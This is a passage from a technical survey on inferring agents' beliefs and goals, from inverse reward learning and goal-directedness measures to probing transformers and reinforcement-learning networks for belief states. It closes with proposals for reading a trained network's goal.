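Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely set the transition probabilities needs only a few experiments to learn everything that behaviour can reveal about the reward. The reward's zero point and unit are still arbitrary, but this is harmless.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch consider agents that choose partly at random, with better actions exponentially more likely. How often an agent picks each action then shows how much more it values one than another. If it picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%, their values differ by ln 4, or about 1.4, in units set by its randomness. That difference combines the immediate reward with all the later rewards that the action makes possible. They prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different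 environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

These results assume that the agent understands each environment and keeps the same goal in all of them. If the agent misjudged q, its choice would reflect the mistake as well as its values. The observer also has to rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that always does what it likes least.

If the agent learns about the corridors through its inputs, the experimenter could use the epsilon-transducer to simulate the agent's response to a sign reading "q = 0.7" instead of building the corridors. However, the epsilon-transducer does not show whether the agent understands or believes the sign.

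### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

A different approach asks whether goals help to explain the system at all. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a system described by the objective it optimises. The observer chooses a set of devices and a set of goals, gives each member a prior weight, and applies Bayes' rule:

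Pr(agent | behaviour) = w A / (w A + (1 − w) D).

Here w is the prior probability that the system is an agent. A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the candidate goals, and D is the same average over the candidate devices. The authors illustrated the method with the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

The answer depends on both sets. Suppose an agent standing between two dishes goes left ten times, and w is one half. Let the candidate goals be "left dish" and "right dish", with equal weight, and let an agent take its preferred action 90% of the time. Then A is 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17 (the right-dish goal adds almost nothing). Two choices of devices lead to opposite verdicts:

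- If a device goes left with some fixed probability, and every such probability is equally likely beforehand, D is 1/11, or 0.09. The system is then probably an agent, with probability 0.66.
- If the only devices are "always left" and "always right", D is 0.5, and the probability that it is an agent falls to 0.26.

An epsilon-transducer is a device in this sense. It gives the true probability of every action, so no explanation in terms of goals can predict better on average. A goal-based explanation can still be preferred if it has a higher prior weight. Suppose a robot finds its way to one cell of a 100-cell maze from wherever it starts. Listing its moves, with one of four directions for each cell, takes 200 bits, while naming the target cell takes less than 7. If prior weights favour short descriptions of this kind, the goal is a far better explanation.

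MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well a given goal predicts a system's choices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, imagines an agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β sets how strongly the goal influences the choice, and β = 0 means choosing at random. For a single decision with m possible actions, the score is

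max over β of E[ log π_β(action | observation) − log(1/m) ],

where π_β is the imagined agent's policy and the average E is over the system's real behaviour. The score is therefore the improvement in prediction over a uniform guess. For a set of candidate goals, it is the highest score that any of them achieves.

Consider two systems that choose between the dishes. Food appears equally often in each dish, and both systems can see where it is. One system always goes left, and the other goes to the food 80% of the time. In bits per decision, their scores are:

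| System | Candidate goal: be at the left dish | Candidate goal: get the food |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the food 80% of the time | 0 | 0.28 |

An observer who considered only food would conclude that the first system had no goal, while one who considered both goals would rate it as more goal-directed than the second. If the observer allows a goal such as "do exactly what this system does", every deterministic system gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world. The score fell, as it should, when they replaced more of an optimal policy's moves with random ones. However, plausible goals are easy to list in a grid world.

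The epsilon-transducer provides the action probabilities that the score needs, including those after observations that have not yet occurred. The average also depends on which situations arise and what the actions lead to, so the observer needs a model of the environment. Levine describes a thermostat rewired to control an air conditioner instead of a heater. It still increases its output whenever the room gets colder, which now cools the room further. Its epsilon-transducer is unchanged, but the goal "keep the room warm" now predicts the opposite of what it does.

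## Do networks trained to predict agents represent each agent's beliefs?

The methods of the previous section infer beliefs and goals from behaviour alone. Another approach is to train a neural network to predict agents and then examine its internal state. The network is usually a transformer, the kind used in today's language models. In next-token training, a transformer reads a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that came next. For each token it has read, the network holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers, and a final step turns them into a prediction. To test whether they contain a belief state, researchers fit a linear probe, which estimates each probability in the belief as a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant.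 They fit the weights on part of the data and test them on the rest. The score, R², is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

### Belief states in small transformers

The main experiment in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three output symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. An optimal observer's beliefs about Mess3 form a fractal in this triangle, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The probe found the same fractal in a plane within the trained network's residual stream, which had 64 numbers per token. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When the researchers paired the residual streams with the wrong beliefs, the probe put every point at the centre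 of the triangle.

Mess3 cannot show whether the network stores beliefs or only its next prediction, because each belief about Mess3 gives different probabilities for the next symbol. A second process can distinguish these possibilities. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. For an observer who knows where each group of three starts, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third.

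The network kept these distinctions. Distances between its internal representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. However, the probe succeeded only when given the residual streams of all the layers together. The paper's explanation is that the last layers can drop information that doesn't affect the next token.

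The theory does not require a network to represent beliefs linearly. The same paper cites a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly, but a linear probe does not find the beliefs in it.

### Separate subspaces for separate processes

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes running side by side. At each step the network received one of 432 tokens, each standing for a combination of the five processes' symbols. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as combinations.

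Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional hidden state, so a joint description has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions. A joint belief takes 242 numbers, since probabilities must add up to 1. Five separate beliefs take two numbers each, or 10 in total. The separate beliefs contain all the information in the joint belief if the processes are independent once the observer has seen the token.

To see which of these the network used, Shai and colleagues counted the directions in the residual stream that accounted for 95% of its variation. They found 11, whereas representing the joint beliefs would have taken 135. Each process also had its own subspace, nearly at right angles to the others, so a change in the belief about one process hardly affected the representation of the rest. The result was similar in a network with 480 numbers per token, more than enough to represent the joint beliefs.

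They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs about each process inaccurate. The observer cannot tell whether a token is genuine and informative about all five processes or random and informative about none, so its beliefs about the processes become correlated. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was heavy, the representations later expanded and the networks recovered the lost accuracy. This suggests that training finds the factored layout first even when it is not the best one.

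In these processes, as in Mess3, each belief gives a different set of next-symbol probabilities. The experiments therefore show how the network arranges predictive information, but cannot show whether it stores more than those probabilities.

### Two agents in a loop

The five processes do not respond to one another as agents do. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on the symbols that two transducers exchange, where each one's output is the other's next input.

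Recall that an observer who sees everything the agents exchange can keep a separate belief about each, despite the feedback. Suppose Ann is either keen or bored, and says yes with probability 0.9 if keen and 0.3 if bored. Ben is either agreeable or contrary. He repeats Ann's message with probability 0.8 if agreeable and 0.2 if contrary. An observer starts with even odds on each, and Ann and Ben both say yes:

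| Possibility | Belief if the observer saw both messages | Belief if the observer saw only Ben's |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keen, Ben agreeable | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Ann keen, Ben contrary | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Ann bored, Ben agreeable | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Ann bored, Ben contrary | 0.05 | 0.31 |

An observer who saw both messages believes that Ann is keen with probability 0.75 and that Ben is agreeable with probability 0.8. Every entry in that column is the product of a probability for Ann and one for Ben, so the observer can store 0.75 and 0.8 instead of the table. The probabilities multiply because Ann's mood influences Ben only through her message, which the observer has seen.

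An observer who saw only Ben's message cannot do this. If Ann is keen, she probably said yes, so Ben is probably agreeable (0.74). If she is bored, she probably said no, so Ben is probably contrary (0.62). The two beliefs are now correlated, so the observer needs three numbers.

The general argument allows each agent's memory to change at every step. Call the agents T and U. Let r be T's memory state, s be U's, and x the symbol that U has just sent to T. The observer's belief starts as a product, b(r) × b(s, x). T then answers with y, and U responds to y with a new symbol x′. Once the observer has seen x and y, the weight of each new combination is

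[Σᵣ b(r) Pr(y, r′ | x, r)] × [Σₛ b(s, x) Pr(x′, s′ | y, s)].

The first bracket involves only T's memory, and the second involves only U's memory and the symbol in transit. Dividing by the total makes each bracket a proper belief, so the new belief is again a product. Beliefs that start independent therefore stay independent, however long the agents interact.

As in the earlier example with three-state agents, the counts of numbers to track for each agent then add instead of multiplying. In the main experiment, where T has three memory states and U has two memory states and two symbols, the observer needs 5 numbers instead of 11.

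These are an observer's beliefs about what is in each agent's memory. The transducers in these experiments have no beliefs of their own. T, for example, is a version of Mess3 in which the incoming symbol selects one of two settings.

### Probing and editing the beliefs

The transformers had four layers, represented each token with 120 numbers, and read sequences of eight tokens. By the end of training, they predicted almost as well as an ideal Bayesian observer. Linear probes on the final layer recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992.

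As a baseline for that figure, probes on untrained networks already scored 0.83 or more when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, probably because the last few tokens reveal most of the belief and even a random network retains them. Training raised the score to at least 0.998. Probes fitted to beliefs from the wrong sequences scored close to zero throughout.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses its beliefs about each agent, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left the other belief alone. They then compared the network's output with the prediction an ideal observer would make from the new pair of beliefs. The edits closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original output and that prediction. When the researchers inserted a belief partway between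 the old one and the new one, the output also moved partway, which is evidence against the idea that the network memorised a set of cases.

The researchers could not make these edits by running the probes in reverse, because some of the directions the probes used correlated with the beliefs but had little effect on the output. They instead fitted a second map, from beliefs to the residual stream.

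The method failed when one agent was a version of the machine with hidden states U and V from the first section, which takes infinitely many states to predict. In three of these four cases, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap. In the fourth, they left the output farther from the target than it was without edits. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why.

The researchers made all of these edits in the last layer, at the last position, and measured their effect only on the prediction of the next token. The edits show that the network's final step reads the two beliefs separately, but not how the earlier layers compute them or whether an edit would carry over to later predictions.

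### More agents, and hidden ones

Separate beliefs about each agent take fewer numbers to represent than one joint belief, and the difference grows quickly with the number of agents. In one experiment, a hub passed each agent's symbol to the next agent in a ring, as in the game of telephone. Each agent had three memory states and three symbols, which makes nine combinations, so for N agents the separate beliefs take 8N numbers and the joint belief takes 9ᴺ − 1.

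| Agents | Numbers for separate beliefs | Numbers for a joint belief | Directions that hold 95% of the joint belief's variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 | 124 |

The last column is the fair comparison, because beliefs vary more in some directions than in others. For three, four and five agents, the number of directions that held 95% of the variation in the network's residual stream differed by at most one from the number for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed between 2.5 and 11 times as many. For three agents, doubling or halving the network's width made little difference.

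Hiding one agent's symbols has the opposite effect, as it did for the observer who could not hear Ann. Ehrlich and colleagues built pairs of agents with five memory states and three symbols each. For an observer who saw both streams, 8 directions held 95% of the variation in the beliefs. For an observer who saw only one stream, about 22 directions held the same share, although this observer received less information and had less to predict.

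They trained three transformers on each of five such pairs, one on the full data and one on each single stream. The number of directions rose from 16 with full data to an average of 27 with one agent hidden. It was higher in all ten comparisons, though by only two directions in the closest case, and the difference disappeared when the threshold was 80% instead of 95%. The networks used about twice as many directions as the separate beliefs required, so the count is only a rough measure of how they store beliefs.

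Counting directions has another problem. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition, and a measure based on variance cannot count such features. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge this and use the probes and edits as additional evidence. They also note that one process may split into agents in several ways, and say they do not know which split a transformer would tend to represent.

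### Other networks and pretrained models

The basic finding appears in recurrent networks as well as transformers. The 2024 paper cites a replication, and Shai and colleagues found factored layouts in two kinds of recurrent network, although the match became less clear as the networks got wider.

Language models are harder to test, because nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, avoided this problem by giving six open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models received no further training and had to work out the rules from the prompt, which took 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

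In each combination of model and process, the best layer's probe had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. As with the untrained network, part of this score is misleading, because in three of the four families of processes, probes also did surprisingly well when the prompt was a simplified string in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. Stronger evidence comes from two families in which different beliefs can give the same next-letter probabilities, where the probes recovered the beliefs better than is possible from the true next-letter probabilities alone.

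Balcells and colleagues also inserted new beliefs at the last ten positions, and the models' predictions shifted to match them. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. It remains unclear whether the part of the belief that goes beyond the next letter affects later predictions. The models also predicted less well than the probe results suggest. The largest typically did about as well as a simple model that remembers only the last three to five letters.

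Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a known variable in ordinary prose by pushing a language model's internal activity in one of eight directions as it wrote. The direction changed about once every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text reached an R² of only 0.49 for the ideal observer's belief about the current direction. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random among the eight, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the direction in the recent words, and only the 0.08 difference reflects knowledge of how the direction changes.

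Neither approach finds beliefs that a model has formed about ordinary text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such beliefs in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. Levinson looked for groups of internal features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. In five of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did.

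Levinson also tested whether pushing the model's activity towards a corner changed its text in the expected way. Only one of the five groups qualified for this test, because the meanings of the other four groups' corners were not reliable enough. That group got the highest steering score of all the groups tested. It seems to track whether a passage is in the first, second or third person, which would make it the closest of these results to a representation of who is speaking. But the group's predictive advantage held only near the corners of the triangle and vanished in the interior, where a belief would be uncertain. Uncertainty is what distinguishes a belief from a label. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

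None of these three tests used data from interacting agents, and Balcells and colleagues leave processes made of several factors to later work. The research groups also overlap. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers co-wrote the 2024 paper, the study of five processes, and the study of six language models. Two of Ehrlich's co-authors also worked on the study of five processes.

### Predicting agents, containing agents and being one

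Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts agents tracks each one separately. Small transformers trained on data with known answers usually do.

A network contains an agent only if one of its parts receives signals, keeps a memory and sends out signals to which other parts respond. Ehrlich and colleagues hope their theory will let researchers divide a large network into such parts, then interpret, audit and steer them one at a time. The subspaces they found are not parts in this sense, because representing an agent's beliefs separately does not make the representation an agent. Their proof that any two streams can be described as two agents does not help find agents in a network, since it would apply to signals between any two parts of any network.

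Whether the network is itself an agent depends on how its outputs are used. During training, its predictions did not affect the data it received, so it was not acting on anything. If someone sampled tokens from it and fed them back in, it would produce both sides of the exchange, with roughly the same statistics as the original transducers. It would then imitate two agents without necessarily having an aim of its own.

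Even a perfect predictor of agents need not represent their goals. It only needs to distinguish pasts that lead to different futures, and several goals can fit the same behaviour, as the example of the agent that always goes left showed. It does not always need a separate model of the agents either. The 2024 paper points out that in a board game such as Othello, the position on the board is the belief state, because it determines the probabilities of all future moves. This would explain why other researchers found a representation of the board inside a transformer trained on Othello games. But it assumes that the players' choices depend only on the position. If a player were following a plan that the board did not reveal, a good predictor would have to track the plan too.

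Text written by people depends heavily on such plans and opinions. Ehrlich and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zhu, Zhang and Wang used a linear probe on a language model's activity to read both the beliefs of a story's main character and those of an observer who knows everything. The two differ when, for example, somebody moves the character's keys while she is out. This comes closer to representing an agent's own beliefs than anything in the transducer experiments, but there is no exact theory of what the representation should look like.

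## Do networks trained to act represent belief states or goals?

Next-token training favors keeping every distinction that improves a network's forecasts, while training by reward favors keeping only those that lead to better actions. In the Tiger problem, the best policy needs five memory states, but a perfect forecaster needs infinitely many. A network could therefore earn the highest possible reward without representing most of the beliefs an ideal observer would have.

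Some training methods require a network to learn more than which actions are good. Q-learning trains a network to output a Q-value for every action, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally. To output exact Q-values for the Tiger problem, a network would have to tell all the leads apart, as an exact information state must.

### Comparing a network with an ideal gambler

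Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on two-armed bandits, which are slot machines with two levers whose average payouts the player does not know. The payouts changed every 20 pulls, so the network had to identify the better lever again each time. They used four bandit tasks and ten tasks in which the network only predicted the next observation. All 14 were simple enough that they could calculate the optimal solution.

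In the simplest bandit, each pull either wins or loses, and an ideal player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each lever. These counts are the causal states of the environment channel, because histories with the same counts lead to the same forecasts for every future series of pulls. With two levers, twenty pulls have about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible sets of counts.

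The trained networks earned almost the same reward as the ideal player. Mikulik and colleagues used a test from computer science to check whether the networks and the ideal player also worked the same way. Machine A simulates machine B if a map from B's states to A's preserves the outputs and the way the states change after each input. The researchers trained a small network to find the best approximate map in each direction. They then measured how far the mapped states were from the true ones, and how much the reward changed when an agent acted from a mapped state.

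Mapping the network's states to the ideal player's counts worked well, but mapping the counts to the network's states often gave the wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this is because a map can merge states but cannot split them. A win followed by a loss on the same lever gives the same counts as a loss followed by a win, but the network may store the two histories differently because nothing in its training pushes it to merge them.

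The state measure alone can be misleading, because on the bandit tasks it was often no worse for untrained networks than for trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to give every history its own internal state, from which a flexible map can recover the counts. Training did not create the networks' low-dimensional structure either. Two to four directions held 90–97% of the variation in the bandit networks' 512 numbers after training, and 94–98% before it.

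In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to more tasks, including the Tiger problem and a version in which the tiger moves. They compared networks trained only by reward with predictive networks, which had a separate module for predicting the next observation and reward. In the predictive networks, the policy received the module's summary of the history, and the reward did not train the module's memory. The predictive networks' states were closer to the ideal beliefs, even on tasks where both designs learned the optimal policy.

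Kuo and colleagues also found tasks that require an agent to seek out information, where only the predictive networks learned to act well. In one task, a player has eleven levers. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the best lever, so a reward of 0.3 means the third. A player has to accept a low reward once to get 5 on every later pull. A network trained only by reward has to learn to pull the eleventh lever and learn what its reward means at the same time.

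### How much of the belief a network keeps

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five kinds of recurrent network by Q-learning. They repeatedly measured during training how many bits of information a network's internal state provides about the ideal belief (their mutual information).

One environment was a T-shaped maze. The first observation shows whether the treasure is up or down at the end of a corridor, and the agent must remember this until it reaches the crossroads. In the other environment, an agent climbs a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude. In a harder version, it also does not know which way it is facing. Across all the networks and stages of training, those with more information about the belief tended to earn more:

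| Environment | Linear correlation of information with reward | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, corridor of 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Maze, corridor of 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Maze, 50 steps, 30% of moves random | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the 50-step maze, the belief contains at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits, because there are 51 positions and two possible layouts. The best networks had about 6.5 bits of information about the belief, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information about the belief.

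That conclusion probably applies to networks trained in this way and not to optimal agents in general. If the agent can recognise the crossroads when it arrives, as in the usual version of this task, it needs to store only one bit, the direction of the treasure. A network that outputs Q-values must store much more, because it also has to track the agent's position in the corridor. The treasure gives a reward of 4 and the discount factor is 0.98, so its discounted value rises from about 1.5 at the start of the corridor to nearly 4 at the end.

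Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that changed at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the networks' information about the maze increased and their information about the irrelevant variables decreased, as the theory of information states would suggest, since such a state can drop whatever does not affect reward. But some irrelevant information remained, and with four such variables the networks still held more bits about them than about the maze, because these variables had more entropy.

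A network also does not necessarily benefit from a state that contains the whole belief. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, calculated beliefs outside the network and gave them to it in different encodings. In one set of tasks, the belief was a map of five radio beacons. When the task was to visit all five beacons, an agent whose encoder had first learned to reconstruct such maps almost always succeeded. This pretraining helped little when the agent had to find the beacon that transmitted least often. Training the encoder to predict that beacon's position helped much more.

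### Extracting an automaton from a policy

A researcher can build a small machine that behaves like the network, rather than compare the network's states with known beliefs. Koul, Greydanus and Fern did this in 2018 for agents that play Atari games, to make the agents' policies easier to understand.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a system for producing controllers whose performance can be calculated exactly. Lexpop trains a recurrent network by reward in a simulated POMDP, then extracts a finite-state controller, which has a limited number of memory states and rules for choosing actions and updating the memory. Combining the controller with the known POMDP gives a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Standard software can calculate the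 controller's expected reward from this chain. This is generally not possible for the network itself, whose memory is a list of continuous numbers.

Lexpop has two extraction methods, and both treat the network as a black box. One is based on Alergia, an older algorithm that merges histories when the events that follow them have similar frequencies, which is similar to grouping pasts into causal states. The other trains a simpler network to imitate the policy and lets the user control the size of the result. Hudák and colleagues report that Lexpop outperforms the best existing solvers on problems with many states.

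The extracted controller models the agent channel, but it is not the epsilon-transducer, because it only approximates the network's behavior and may not have the fewest possible states. Samples from the network's own runs also don't show how the network would respond to observations that its environment never produces.

### Which kind of state did the researchers find?

The studies by Mikulik, Kuo and Lambrechts all compared networks' internal states with beliefs about the environment. But a state that matches such a belief may belong to the environment channel, the agent channel or the joint process, and data from the agent's own runs may not be enough to tell which.

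In the Tiger problem, the best agent only ever encounters five different leads, where the lead is the number of growls heard on the left minus the number heard on the right since a door was last opened. Each lead corresponds to one belief, one state of the five-state controller and one causal state of the joint process. A probe could therefore recover the belief perfectly from a network that had learned only the controller's routine, even though that network would lose track of the belief if it had to keep listening.

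A network that acts must at least distinguish the causal states of its own agent channel, because its internal state determines how it responds to later observations. The question is whether it distinguishes anything more.

The analysis in *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) depends on a fixed policy in a way that is easy to miss. The paper uses linear probes to study transformers trained on games of chance, and justifies them by arguing that, under a fixed policy, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief. This is true only if the hidden state includes whatever the players remember. For example, the earlier controller re-tosses a hidden bit and then holds it once or twice. Its belief that the bit is 1 can be 0.8 both when it is about to hold and when it is about to re-toss, but the probability that the next reading is 1 is 0.68 in the first case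 and 0.5 in the second. No fixed set of weights on the belief about the bit gives both numbers.

An experiment could separate the three kinds of state by making the agent's body do things that its policy never does. Suppose a network trained by reward behaves exactly like this controller, and that readings of the bit are wrong one time in five. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe for the belief on the network's ordinary runs, then leave the probe unchanged.
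2. Stop the network after "re-toss, read 0, hold, read 0" in some runs and after "re-toss, read 1, hold, read 0" in others. It is about to re-toss in both, and the beliefs are 0.06 and 0.5.
3. Hold the bit instead of re-tossing it, and give the network the true action and the new reading.
4. Apply the probe in the runs where the new reading is 1. The correct beliefs are now 0.2 and 0.8.

The probe should give different results for the three kinds of state:

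| The network distinguishes only the causal states of | Probe after a re-toss that reads 0 or 1 | Probe after the forced hold |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and agent channels | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.2 or 0.8 |
| Joint process | 0.2 or 0.8 | Same value for both histories |
| Agent channel | Same value for both readings | Same value for both histories |

The joint process fails the forced test because it merges the two histories as soon as the controller is about to re-toss, and nothing that happens afterwards can separate them.

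In this experiment, the network must receive its previous action as an input, as the networks of Lambrechts and Kuo do, or it could not detect that the action had been overridden. The researcher should run the same test on an untrained network for comparison. The forced actions must also be absent from training, because random exploration would make the joint process keep the environment channel's distinctions. Even then, a bad result might mean only that unfamiliar inputs disrupt the network. Forcing actions that the policy would have produced anyway would test whether the intervention itself causes harm.

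The closest existing test is in an appendix to the paper by Lambrechts and colleagues. For one type of network, they replaced between 0% and 100% of the trained agent's choices with exploratory ones and measured the mutual information again. The mutual information rose during training at every level of randomness, but was lower when more actions were random. They conclude that the learned states generalise reasonably well.

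Their test cannot distinguish the three kinds of state, however. The networks had already explored during training, taking 20% of their actions at random. The researchers also re-estimated the information at each level of randomness, so they did not check whether one fixed decoding of the network's state stayed correct. Some of the decline may have nothing to do with the network, because an agent that moves at random may see less of the maze, which leaves fewer bits to know about its position.

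Baltieri and colleagues leave applying their three models to trained AI systems for future work. They suggest extending existing searches for beliefs about the environment to include beliefs a system might have about itself or its interaction with the environment.

### Has anyone found a goal this way?

No study found so far has used these tools to identify a trained network's goal, and none has reconstructed an epsilon-transducer from a trained reinforcement-learning agent. This is based on two arXiv searches, one for such transducers and one for belief probes in trained reinforcement-learning agents since 2025. Neither search was specifically about reading goals from networks, so other work on the question may exist.

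The experiments above were not designed to find goals. A probe can find only something that varies between histories, and the reward rule in these tasks is fixed. For example, the maze's treasure is always worth 4.

In one of Kuo and colleagues' tasks, the goal does vary. An agent moves a cart along a track towards a hidden target at one end, and infers which end from the cart's position and a noisy reward. But a network that represents the target's location represents a belief about its environment rather than a goal, because an agent trying to avoid the target would need the same belief.

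Q-learning networks are a partial exception, because their designers train them to output values. An observer who knows the environment and the discount factor can rearrange the Bellman equation to recover the reward for an action:

reward = Q-value of the action − γ × average of the best Q-value at the next step.

In the maze, turning the right way at the crossroads has a Q-value of 4, and the step that leads there has a Q-value of 0.98 × 4 = 3.92. The reward for that step is therefore 3.92 − 0.98 × 4 = 0, so the observer learns that the agent values the treasure and not the walking. The calculation requires knowing that the agent picks the action with the highest output. Any errors in the network's estimates carry over to the inferred rewards, and they are likely to be largest for actions the agent rarely tried. The calculation can't be done from the outputs of a network that gives only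 action probabilities, because they don't include Q-values.

A direct test would train many networks with different rewards that all lead to the same behaviour. For example, some could be rewarded for going left and others for finding food that is usually on the left, until all of them always go left. If a classifier could identify which reward had trained new networks from their internal states, those states would contain evidence about the goal that no epsilon-transducer of the behaviour could provide. The researchers would have to give all the networks identical inputs during the test, including any reward signal, so that the classifier could not infer the training reward from differences in input.
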